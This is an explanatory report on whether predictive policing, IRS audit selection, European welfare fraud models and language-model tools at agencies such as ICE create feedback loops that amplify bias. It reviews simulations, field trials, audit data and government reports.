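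Public reporting of crime could also create a feedback loop if it depends on what the police do. Isaac's dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), cites two studies that suggest it does. Levitt (1998) found that in large American cities, a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which households reported thefts. Desmond and colleagues (2016) estimated that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. The first effect would make crime look higher in heavily patrolled areas, and the second would make it look lower in badly policed ones. Neither study involved forecasting software, so they are evidence only for the step of the loop in which policing affects reporting.

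### Comparing PredPol with hot spots policing in Baltimore

A police force that gives up predictive software still has to decide where to patrol. Many forces use hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of recent recorded crime. Semsar and colleagues compared this approach with PredPol in a simulation based on crime records from Baltimore.

Semsar and colleagues represented hot spots policing with kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded crime into a small smooth hill on the map and adds the hills together. One version used the past month's crimes, and another used about a year of crimes to match the data PredPol received. They wrote their own version of PredPol from a simplified published formula, so the results may not apply exactly to the commercial product.

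Each simulation started on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Every day, the algorithm assigned officers to neighbourhoods, and each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes and three would detect 87.5%. The crimes that officers detected went into the data for the next day's forecast. Semsar and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or aggravated assaults only, and a 40% chance or no chance that the public would report each crime.

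PredPol did better on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But its advantage tended to shrink over time. On the first day, PredPol was the most accurate method in four settings. On the last day, the long-history version of hot spots policing was the most accurate in six.

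Over the 300 days, police presence relative to crime became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under hot spots policing with one month of data, and in three under hot spots policing with the longer history. That fits the urn model, in which a longer history slows the drift. PredPol also uses old records, but it gives recent crimes more weight, so newly discovered crimes can change its forecasts quickly. A police force that chooses between the methods based on a short pilot could pick the one that deteriorates faster.

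The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. When the researchers used only aggravated assaults, the neighbourhoods that most often received too many officers were nearly all Black. When they used all crimes, PredPol usually shifted policing towards White neighbourhoods over time. Eight of the ten neighbourhoods it most often over-policed in those settings were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. In some settings the racial gap narrowed, but only because policing was shifting from one group of neighbourhoods to the other. Semsar and colleagues suspect that a longer run would have carried this shift past equality and widened the gap again.

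Here, a neighbourhood is "over-policed" if its share of officers exceeds its share of recorded crime. The simulation treats Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes, with the same reporting rate everywhere. If the real records overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods, the simulation counts the excess as real crime and measures only the bias that the algorithm and the loop add. Its finding about White neighbourhoods therefore doesn't contradict the Oakland study, which compared police records with an outside estimate.

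Semsar and colleagues also assume that patrols do not deter crime. They stopped their run at 300 days because real crime patterns shift over longer periods, which would make it hard to tell the loop's effect from ordinary change. A parallel run without feedback can help tell them apart. Semsar and colleagues describe a study that included one, in which Chapman and colleagues (2022) ran PredPol's algorithm on artificial crimes scattered at random and sent police to the ten top-ranked areas. Hotspots formed within 48 days, although no area was truly more prone to crime than the others. No hotspots formed when they removed the feedback.

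### The Los Angeles trial

Simulations have to assume how officers behave. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) instead uses arrest data from a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

Each day in each division, the algorithm and a human crime analyst each separately mapped 20 boxes, measuring 500 feet by 500 feet, where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from cars. A random draw decided which map officers received. Officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it, and their managers encouraged them to patrol the boxes in any spare time. The trial produced between 124 and 234 usable days per division.

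Across the divisions as a whole, the racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but recorded crime also roughly doubled or rose even more.

| Division | Arrests in boxes: analyst, then algorithm | Arrests of Black people: analyst, then algorithm | Arrests per recorded crime: analyst, then algorithm |
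|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33, 61 | 2, 9 | 14.9%, 8.5% |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for unequal numbers of days) | 34, 57 | 9, 15 | 7.0%, 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102, 208 | 71, 158 | 10.3%, 10.7% |

The racial mix of arrests inside the boxes did not differ significantly either (p = 0.40), though the numbers are small. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. A simple 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 4 percentage points lower in the algorithm's boxes to about 17 points higher, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

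Even a much larger trial of this kind would provide little evidence about a long-run loop. The trial compared days within the same division, and both the algorithm and the analysts could draw on crimes that the police had recorded on either kind of day. If Monday's patrols led officers to record more crime in a box, that could influence both of Tuesday's maps. Comparing algorithm days with analyst days would then cancel out much of the loop's effect. The trial also measured who was arrested on the day, whereas a loop would change the forecasts over many days. And if the analysts were already sending officers to the wrong places, the comparison would not reveal that the algorithm was doing the same.

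Brantingham and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies had relied on hypothetical scenarios, and a police department deciding whether to replace its analysts' maps needs to know what would change on the street. They also argue that the Oakland simulation used the wrong sort of data. Most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, so any loop would send officers towards places where residents are calling for help. This is a reasonable point for burglary and car theft. Patrols may even have reduced recorded crime, whereas a loop would increase it. An average level of patrolling was associated with a 7.4% drop in crime on algorithm days and a 3.5% drop on analyst days, although the trial could not establish that the algorithm prevented more crime.

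Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this narrow use. They say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with or whether stops and searches changed, and they write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses data on arrests or discretionary crimes.

Isaac, who co-wrote the Oakland study, reanalysed the trial and reported a significant rise in arrests of Black people inside the algorithm's boxes. But he appears to have applied a test designed for counts to arrest rates per 100,000 residents, which can make a few arrests in a small population look like many. In Foothill, where Black people made up only 3.4% of residents, the rise was from two arrests to nine.

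His breakdown of the arrests is more useful. By his count, offences such as loitering and drug possession accounted for over 41% of arrests in Foothill during the trial, and property crimes for about 11%. Officers sent to prevent burglary were working in a division where many arrests were for discretionary offences. The algorithm in the trial did not learn from those arrests, but a department that fed such arrests into its software could directly create a feedback loop.

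### Forecasts from departments that used the software

The Markup analysed 5.9 million forecasts that PredPol made for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021 and left unprotected online. It compared the forecasts with census data for neighbourhoods of about 600 to 3,000 people. In 32 of the 38 places, the most heavily targeted 5% of neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. For all 11 departments that supplied arrest data, the most targeted neighbourhoods also had more arrests per resident than average.

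A loop could produce this pattern, but so could inherited bias or real differences in crime. PredPol's chief executive said that the software targeted some areas more heavily because their residents reported more crime. The Markup could not determine the cause from the forecasts alone. It found in police reports that arrests in some forecast areas mostly followed calls from the public, while in others officers on patrol had often started the encounter.

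The Markup also found that arrest rates in forecast areas were about the same on days with and without a forecast. If officers were following the forecasts, this is evidence against a large immediate effect on arrests. It is much weaker evidence against a slow loop, which could raise arrests in an area on both kinds of days.

It is also unclear whether officers followed the forecasts. The Markup filed more than 100 public records requests, including for logs of when officers visited the forecast locations, and nearly every department refused to provide those logs. Portage, Michigan, supplied two days' worth. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most forecast locations and more than an hour at some.

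Plainfield, New Jersey, did provide useful logs, and they show that the second step of the loop rarely happened there. Officers visited the forecast box during the forecast period in only 129 of 23,760 cases, and police officials said that even those visits were coincidences. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) could therefore check the forecasts with little interference from patrols. Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 0.6% matched a reported crime of that type at the predicted time and place. For burglary forecasts, 0.1% did.

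The Markup judged the software slightly better than picking locations at random. The match rates were low partly because each prediction covered a single block for less than 12 hours. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a box placed at random would have matched a robbery or assault roughly 0.05% of the time. The software's predictions matched robberies and assaults about ten times as often as random placement would have, and burglaries about twice as often, though officers who knew the town might have done as well.

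A hit rate cannot show whether there is a loop, because patrols that create records also create hits. Isaac quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil's account of a 2013 trial in Kent, England, where police included nuisance offences in PredPol's data. The forecasts were ten times as efficient as random patrols, and the model was best at predicting nuisance offences, which officers often discover by being there.

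In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) identified 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing around the time that courts or government investigators were dealing with unlawful or biased policing there. They compared the dates and found that in nine jurisdictions, records from the period of misconduct were available to the predictive system. Chicago's system took in such data directly. They judged the risk of this to be extremely high in New Orleans, but too little information was public to assess it in Maricopa County, Arizona.

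The comparison of dates shows that a model could have learned from tainted records, but not how much those records changed its forecasts. Richardson and colleagues also describe misconduct that weakens the case for relying on reported crime. Retired New York police commanders told researchers that pressure to show falling crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures, and some accounts described commanders going to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Police can therefore influence the data on reported crimes as well as on those they discover themselves. In a simulation by Brantingham that Semsar and colleagues summarise, adding 10% more crimes noticeably changed the model's parameters, while a much larger share of crimes had to be removed to have a similar effect.

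### Forecasts about people

Some systems score people instead of places. In 2013 Chicago police had a "heat list" of about 400 people whom an analysis of arrests and locations had linked to possible future violence. Lum and Isaac write that a police commander visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, to warn him against committing further crimes, although he had no violent criminal record. The Chicago Sun-Times found that 85% of the people with the highest scores in a later version of the list were Black men.

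Isaac summarises an evaluation by Saunders and colleagues (2016), which found that the list had no measurable effect on the number of homicides and that officers often used it to find leads in unsolved shootings. This use could create a loop in which a high score brings a person to detectives' attention, an arrest may follow, and the arrest may raise the score. There is evidence for the first step. Checking the last step would require successive versions of the list, with the records that changed each person's score.

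Police can also visit the people a system flags often enough to generate many new records. The Tampa Bay Times reported that sheriff's deputies in Pasco County, Florida, made more than 12,500 checks on people the department's system had picked out. At least one in ten of those people were minors, many of whom had only one or two previous arrests.

### Data for a decisive test

The main tests of place-based systems leave different gaps.

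| Test | Forecasts | Where officers went | How patrols changed the records | Effect on later forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Algorithm run on real records | Assumed | Assumed (20% more crimes) | Simulated |
| Bogotá | Models run on artificial crimes | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Baltimore | Algorithms run on real records | Simulated | Assumed (50% detection per officer) | Simulated |
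| Los Angeles trial | Used in the field | Logged | Arrests and crimes compared by type of map | Not tested |
| The Markup's 38 jurisdictions | Supplied to police | Almost no data | Arrests compared in 11 departments | Not tested |

The simulations show that these algorithms can amplify a bias when patrols add to the records. The field studies show that forecasts often fell most heavily on Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods, and that officers sometimes ignored the forecasts. Neither group of studies measures how much real patrols that follow a forecast add to the data used for the next one.

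A police department could measure a feedback loop with four kinds of data: every forecast, including those officers ignored; logs of where officers went and for how long; a note on each crime record of whether the record began with a member of the public or an officer; and a copy of the data used at each retraining.

The Los Angeles trial came close to providing such a test. Each day, officers were randomly given either the algorithm's map or a crime analyst's map, so the algorithm's boxes directed patrols on some days and not on others. Comparing recorded crime in those boxes between the two kinds of day would show how much patrols add or prevent, and separating incidents that officers discovered from those the public reported would show how. Retraining the algorithm with and without the discoveries from directed patrols would then show how much those discoveries change its forecasts.

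To see whether the effect builds up, a department would have to randomise whole districts instead of days and keep their training data separate. It would train some districts' models on everything the police recorded, and others only on calls from the public. The trial would have to run through many rounds of retraining. It would also need a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, because a growing gap between the two groups' forecasts would not show which were more accurate.

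## Testing for a loop in tax audits and benefit fraud checks

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, audits a small random sample of returns alongside those it has reason to suspect. The sample gives it a measure of tax errors that does not depend on its suspicions, whereas police forces seldom have a measure of crime that is independent of where officers go. Researchers have used the sample to study which taxpayers the agency's selection methods burden and which errors those methods miss.

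### Racial disparities in American tax audits

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated how many Black taxpayers the agency audits. Their data covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. For each return, they used the main filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to calculate the probability that the filer was Black.

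They then turned these probabilities into tax audit rates in two ways. The first splits each taxpayer between the groups, so that someone with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. Because this mixes the groups, it tends to understate the gap between them. The second fits a straight line through audit rates at different probabilities and uses its values at 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap if people with a high probability of being Black also differ in other ways that attract audits, such as income. Elzayn and colleagues checked both methods on about 2.5 million taxpayers whose race appeared in North Carolina's voter records. The errors were in the expected directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

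"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of the rest.

Much of the gap comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that the IRS administers through tax returns. In the main breakdown, 70% to 73% of the gap came from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants, though other ways of dividing up the gap put this share between 32% and 83%. The IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants, again on the lower estimate. About a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits people who claim it more than four times as often as people who don't.

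An automated process selects most of these returns, and race is not one of its inputs. Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts, so differences in unpaid tax do not explain the gap.

Elzayn and colleagues therefore looked at what the IRS was trying to find. Its main program for EITC returns targets overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays out even if they exceed the tax owed. Claimants can also underreport tax in other ways, such as by hiding business income. Using nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014, the researchers simulated different targets while keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%. They also simulated an "oracle", an imaginary selector given every return's true errors in advance.

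| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest true credit overclaims (oracle) | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest true total underreporting (oracle) | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the disparity. The largest sums are missing from the returns of business owners who report so little of their high income that they appear to qualify for the EITC. These owners are disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits more often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Random tax audits found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes to the gap, because the rules stop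 people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

The choice of target explains only part of the gap between Black and other claimants. When returns are selected for overclaimed credits, the gap is 1.08 percentage points with the oracle but 1.75 points with a model that has to predict them, because the model's errors fall unevenly. One possible reason is that the IRS checks children against birth records, and the father's details are missing much more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

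A gap like this can arise without a feedback loop. The simulated models learned from random tax audits, so the agency's earlier suspicions could not have determined which returns they learned from. Even so, the model that predicted overclaimed credits produced a gap of 1.75 points, close to the actual gap of 1.96. A loop could still have contributed to the actual gap, since different mechanisms can produce gaps of similar size. Elzayn and colleagues found comparable disparities for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, which is some evidence against a fast runaway loop but not against one that only preserves an old skew, as the proportional rule did for North and South.

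An agency could therefore break every feedback loop and still have this disparity. If the IRS trained only on random audits but kept looking for overclaimed credits, it would still audit Black claimants more than twice as often as others. Changing what the IRS looks for would work better but cost more per case. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return includes substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but in the short term the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

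The IRS later confirmed the disparity, according to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. Daniel Werfel, then its commissioner, said the agency had moved to "dramatically reduce" the number of these audits and had changed how it selected them, MarketBeat's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers* (2024) reported. Halving every audit rate would halve the gap in percentage points, but Black claimants would still face nearly three times the rate of others, because only a change in selection can alter that ratio.

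### Predicting whether tax is missing or how much

The choice of model also affects which income groups face tax audits. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared models that predict whether someone has underreported their tax by more than $200 with models that predict how much they underreported. They trained and tested all the models on random audits. Each model then selected the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, matching the average audit rate from 2010 to 2014.

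The simplest model, linear discriminant analysis, resembles the IRS's traditional method. Random forests and gradient boosting are more flexible and combine many decision trees. The no-change rate is the share of tax audits that find no substantial error.

| Model | What it predicts | Tax found per year | No-change rate | Cost of tax audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether tax is missing | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
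| Random forest | Whether tax is missing | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Whether tax is missing | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | How much is missing | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Gradient boosting | How much is missing | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest that predicts whether tax is missing is rarely wrong about the people it selects. Almost all of them have lower-middle or middle incomes and none are in the top fifth, even though the random tax audits showed that high earners misreport most often and by the largest amounts. Black and colleagues suggest that misreporting is harder to predict at high incomes, so a model that ranks people by the likelihood of missing tax leaves out high earners. The models that predict how much tax is missing select far more high earners. They find more than three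 times as much missing tax as the first random forest, but at least a fifth of their tax audits find none.

Black and colleagues did not retrain any model on its own selections. If the IRS retrained the first random forest this way, the new data would include nobody from the highest-earning fifth, just as the inspection records stopped including South when every visit went to North. The model would still appear to work well because its no-change rate would be low.

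Standard fairness techniques did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained the random forest to have equal error rates across income groups, the tax it found fell from $3.05 billion to $0.53 billion, and it still selected too few of the highest earners. Requiring instead that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced the tax found by only about $50 million, but the model still found less than a third as much as the models that predict amounts.

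The cost of tax audits can push them back towards the poor whichever model the agency uses. Auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million and selected the cases with the best return per dollar, nearly all the audits fell on people with lower incomes, much as they did in reality in 2014. These audits are cheap partly because the IRS has chosen to do them by post and to treat a taxpayer's failure to reply as an admission.

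### When a missing reply counts as an error

Counting missing replies in this way could create a feedback loop. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes in *Tax Enforcement* (2024) how the IRS chooses which returns claiming refundable credits to audit. The IRS first uses a planning tool to decide how many audits of each type to conduct each month. The tool bases its predictions on past results, including how often taxpayers replied and how often audits led to no change. A separate program, the Dependent Database, then flags and scores individual returns, and the IRS works down from the highest score until it has filled its planned workload.

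The IRS closes a case by default if the taxpayer does not reply or sends too little evidence. If it has not yet paid the refund, it withholds the money and records a change, just as it would for a confirmed error. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits selected through the Dependent Database ended because the taxpayer did not reply.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a planner. Suppose the IRS audits 100 returns of each of two types.

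| Result | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors | 60 | 25 |
| Confirmed correct | 40 | 25 |
| No reply, recorded as a change | 0 | 50 |
| Recorded no-change rate | 40% | 25% |
| No-change rate among people who replied | 40% | 50% |

A planner who wants a low no-change rate will prefer type B, even though type A produced more than twice as many confirmed errors. Suppose the next plan has 40 tax audits of type A and 160 of type B, and each type's results occur at the same rates as before. The overall no-change rate improves from 32.5% to 28%, but the number of confirmed errors falls from 85 to 64. Type B's recorded no-change rate is still 25%, so the planner would see no reason in the new results to reverse the decision.

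Unlike in the policing loop, the agency here does examine the case, but it records an outcome without establishing that it is correct. More tax audits of the same kind, or a longer history of them, would not help because they would add more misleading records.

GAO presents this as a risk and does not measure whether the IRS's plans have shifted this way. IRS officials told GAO that in recent years they had planned audits to maximise revenue, not to minimise the no-change rate. That may not reduce the risk much, because a withheld refund presumably counts as revenue too. The officials also said that earlier research had not found large numbers of eligible people among those who failed to reply. If most of these people had claimed too much, the loop would do less harm. But the officials acknowledged that some were probably eligible, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely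 to reply than others. The officials estimated that the records overstate errors to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others.

The IRS built the model that scored individual returns from historical tax audit data, introduced it in 2009 and replaced it in 2024. If the agency never retrained it in those 15 years, any bias in it would have persisted without a feedback loop through the model. Its successor uses more modern machine learning and had a lower no-change rate in a pilot. But it also selected a high share of cases that ended by default, so the lower rate does not prove that it was better at finding errors.

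GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate in three ways: for all cases, without any defaults, and without the defaults caused by missing replies. The IRS agreed and said in January 2025 that it would bring the three rates to its annual review that June. In July 2026, GAO still listed this and its five other recommendations as open. With several years of these figures for each type of return, an assessor could check whether the IRS had moved audits towards types where few taxpayers reply, and whether confirmed errors had fallen as a result.

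### Whether models should learn from past tax audits

Several newer IRS models avoid this problem because the agency trains them on current tax returns rather than the results of audits. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent watchdog, examines such models for individuals, medium-sized corporations and large partnerships. The models for individuals and corporations estimate what each line of a return should contain, given the other lines, and assign a higher risk to lines that differ more from the estimate. The partnership model also looks for unusual entries.

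Such a model uses no labels, so past tax audits cannot bias it through them. People can still introduce bias when they use the results. For individual returns, the IRS sends the examiner the three issues the model ranks as most suspicious, and the examiner can ignore them or add others. Examiners may look hardest at the listed issues. The risk is lower with the corporate model, because the staff who review the returns it selects do not see its scores.

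But an unusual entry may be correct, as when a family has large medical bills. And if most people in a trade hide the same share of their income, their returns will look normal. A model that never receives audit results cannot correct for either mistake. TIGTA also found that the IRS had no adequate process for showing whether the models worked better than the methods they replaced.

TIGTA therefore advised the IRS to use the results of completed audits to improve the models. The models should stop recommending issues that consistently lead to no tax adjustment, and start recommending issues they missed in which examiners keep finding errors. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

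Some evidence suggests that a tax agency can learn from cases it did not choose at random. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used Italian data on sole proprietors and the tax audits that officials had selected. With a method designed to account for that selection, they found that the agency could raise substantially more revenue by choosing better which taxpayers to audit. An agency that ignored its past audit results would give up such gains and keep auditing people whose returns are correct.

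If the IRS wrongly stops examining an issue in tax audits, it gets no new results that could correct the mistake. Suppose an issue worth examining leads to an adjustment in 20% of the audits that cover it, and the IRS examines it ten times a year. There is about an 11% chance that all ten audits find nothing. If the IRS drops any issue that has such a year, it has a 43% chance of dropping this one within five years. By contrast, the IRS keeps examining an issue that looks more productive than it is, so later results will correct that mistake.

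The word "consistently" in TIGTA's advice offers some protection. With 50 examinations instead of ten, the chance that such an issue never leads to an adjustment is about one in 70,000. But tax evasion changes, and an issue that the IRS dropped for good reasons may become important a few years later. Taxpayers may also notice that the IRS no longer checks it.

TIGTA's other suggestion, to learn from the issues that examiners add, gives dropped issues another way back onto the model's list. But it depends on examiners continuing to look beyond that list, and they will look where they already expect to find something. The IRS could also keep examining a few dropped issues at random. Feeding results back is therefore sound advice for issues that the IRS still examines, but using those results to stop examining an issue altogether is risky. The risk would be greater in tax audits by post if the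 IRS counted missing replies as productive results.

The model for individual returns finishes its last run of the season before most of the tax audits have ended, and corporate cases take more than a year on average. A feedback loop that depends on these results would therefore develop slowly, and correcting it would also be slow.

The IRS has already faced a choice between the measures that Black and colleagues compared. In a pilot, another of its models for selecting individual returns would have produced more tax per hour of work but also a higher no-change rate. The IRS had not decided whether to use the model when TIGTA reported. If the agency judged it mainly by its no-change rate, it might reject a model that was better at finding unpaid tax. Such choices are becoming more common. The Star-Telegram reported a later GAO count of 126 uses of AI at the IRS, two thirds of which started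 between June 2022 and June 2025.

### Benefit checks in Rotterdam, Sweden and Amsterdam

European benefit agencies have used similar models to decide whom to investigate for fraud. Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine learning model between 2017 and 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training file, which covered 12,707 earlier investigations. The newsroom published its analysis with WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

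The reporters varied the characteristics of imaginary recipients to see how their scores changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Some of the model's 315 inputs were caseworkers' impressions of people, so officials' prejudices could enter the data directly. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after outside criticism.

This points to inherited bias. The training file also had selective labels, because it covered only people the city had already investigated. To show a loop, the reporters would also have needed a later training file, to check whether the new fraud cases came from people the model had ranked highly.

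Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, had investigated some people at random, which allowed a stronger test. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed its checks on a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. Their data covered more than 6,000 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, about 1,000 of them chosen at random. In *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024), they found that the agency's model disproportionately flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds, low incomes or no degree. Among people who had done nothing wrong, it was also more likely to flag those in these groups. The agency said that its system complied with Swedish law.

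The random cases make this better evidence of biased selection than Rotterdam's training file, but they come from a single year, so they cannot show whether the bias came from earlier investigations or whether it was growing.

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, before using it. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on past investigations and found that it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than other applicants. The city then reweighted the training cases, which greatly reduced the disparity in tests on old data.

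In a 2023 pilot with real applications, the bias returned in a different form, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than others. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Correcting the old records had not made the model fair to new applicants. Amsterdam abandoned the project before training another model on the pilot's results, so no feedback loop could form.

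## Tracing how agency records reach a language model

The models in Chicago, Rotterdam and Amsterdam turned past cases into scores, so an assessor looking for a feedback loop could start with the training file. An agency's records can reach a language model through other routes as well as its training data, and one system can use several routes at once.

| Route | How the model and the records meet | What else must happen before a loop closes |
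|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The agency or a vendor trains the model on past records | The model's output influences new records, and a later round of training includes them |
| Retrieval | A search program adds past records to the prompt | The model's output influences new records, and later searches find them |
| Drafting | An official files text that the model wrote | The filed text trains a later model or enters its prompt |
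| Guiding officials | Officials act on the model's summaries, labels or rankings | Their actions create records, and those records train or inform a later model |

Agency records reach a model through fine-tuning and retrieval, and the model's output gets back into the records through drafting and guidance. A feedback loop needs at least one path in each direction, so fine-tuning a model once on old records does not create one by itself. People can also close the loop, for example when a supervisor rewrites the model's instructions to reflect last year's cases.

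### A loop without training on agency data

A model that nobody has trained on agency data can still take part in a loop, because retrieval can supply it with the agency's records. Shanghai Government Procurement's *人工智能+全量警情子系统建设项目*, an undated tender specification, describes a system for Shanghai's police that has most of the parts needed for such a loop. The system would use AI to analyse all police incidents. Language models would read the incident records, group those that involve the same person or place, and write risk reports. One component would search the past 180 days for repeat incidents involving people it had marked as risks. The system would then send the reports to district branches for officers to check and act on.

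Suppose that three incidents in 180 days trigger a report, that an officer visits the person every 60 days while the reports continue, and that the force logs each visit as an incident. (These details are invented, apart from the 180 days.) After 180 days the original incidents no longer count, but three visits have replaced them. The person stays on the list indefinitely without doing anything further, even though nobody has retrained the model.

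The force could break this loop by counting only calls from the public and leaving out its own visits. To do that, it would have to note what prompted each record.

### Language models in American immigration enforcement

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of how it uses AI, with a field for training data. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, had 51 entries for 2025, nearly twice as many as for 2024, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

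One entry, DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, covers tips that the public submits online. Since May 2025, a language model in software from the data company Palantir has added a short summary to each tip and suggested a category from a fixed list, so that staff can act sooner on tips in urgent categories. The commercial model has had no additional training on agency data.

The model's output affects which tips staff reach first, but the entry does not mention any results returning to the model, so the system as described has no feedback loop. A loop could still form through a manager's planning. If the manager divided next year's follow-ups between types of tip in proportion to confirmed cases, a skew in the model's urgent labels could persist, as the skew between North and South did. Buying a better language model would not remove the skew, because it would already be in the manager's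 figures.

ICE's lead-finding tool, ELITE, comes closer to a loop. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* explains that a language model extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records, and that officers decide which leads to pursue. ICE used none of its data to develop or train the model, but in operation the model processes ICE records, including some from the agency's Enforcement Integrated Database. If officers go to one of these addresses, arrest a second person there and record the arrest in that database, the new record could supply a later lead. DHS does not describe this last step, so it is an inference. An assessor would need to find out whether ELITE receives records of arrests that followed from its leads.

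*ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (FedScoop, 2026) reported that ELITE is one of 46 active uses that DHS first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. DHS argued that the tool outputs only addresses and that officers review them. In the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls the department's general reliance on human review a fallacy and cites reporting that ICE agents use an app to map "potential deportation targets" in an area. Although officers can reject a wrong address, human review does little to stop a feedback loop because they cannot review the people for whom the tool produced no lead.

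These descriptions come from the inventory DHS posted in January 2026, before it revised the inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes to several other ICE tools but none to these two, though their entries may also have changed.

ICE's planned AI assistant, STELLA, was still in pre-deployment in July. *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes ICE's response to a public records request. Developers will be able to experiment with retrieval on the platform. ICE did not disclose which types of its data it had used to train or fine-tune the assistant, and said it was still choosing the models.

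ICE's investigators were also due to test a language model for searching their own reports. According to Defense Daily's *DHS Plans AI Pilot Projects In Three Mission Areas*, this 2024 plan was meant to detect more networks linked to fentanyl. As with retrieved inspection reports, a feedback loop would form if leads from these searches produced new reports that later searches found.

Two tools can also form a feedback loop together when neither does alone. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that ICE is building a common data and AI layer that links its investigators' records with those of its deportation officers. One tool might produce a lead that ends in an arrest, and another might retrieve the arrest record. An assessor who checked each inventory entry separately would miss the connection.

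### Few confirmed cases of fine-tuning

Confirmed public cases of agencies deploying language models fine-tuned on their own enforcement records are hard to find. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, call fine-tuning for policing "rare" and name only one exception, academic research on predictive policing using American data. They expect most police tools to use commercial models, which can now match smaller fine-tuned models on many complex tasks with just a good prompt.

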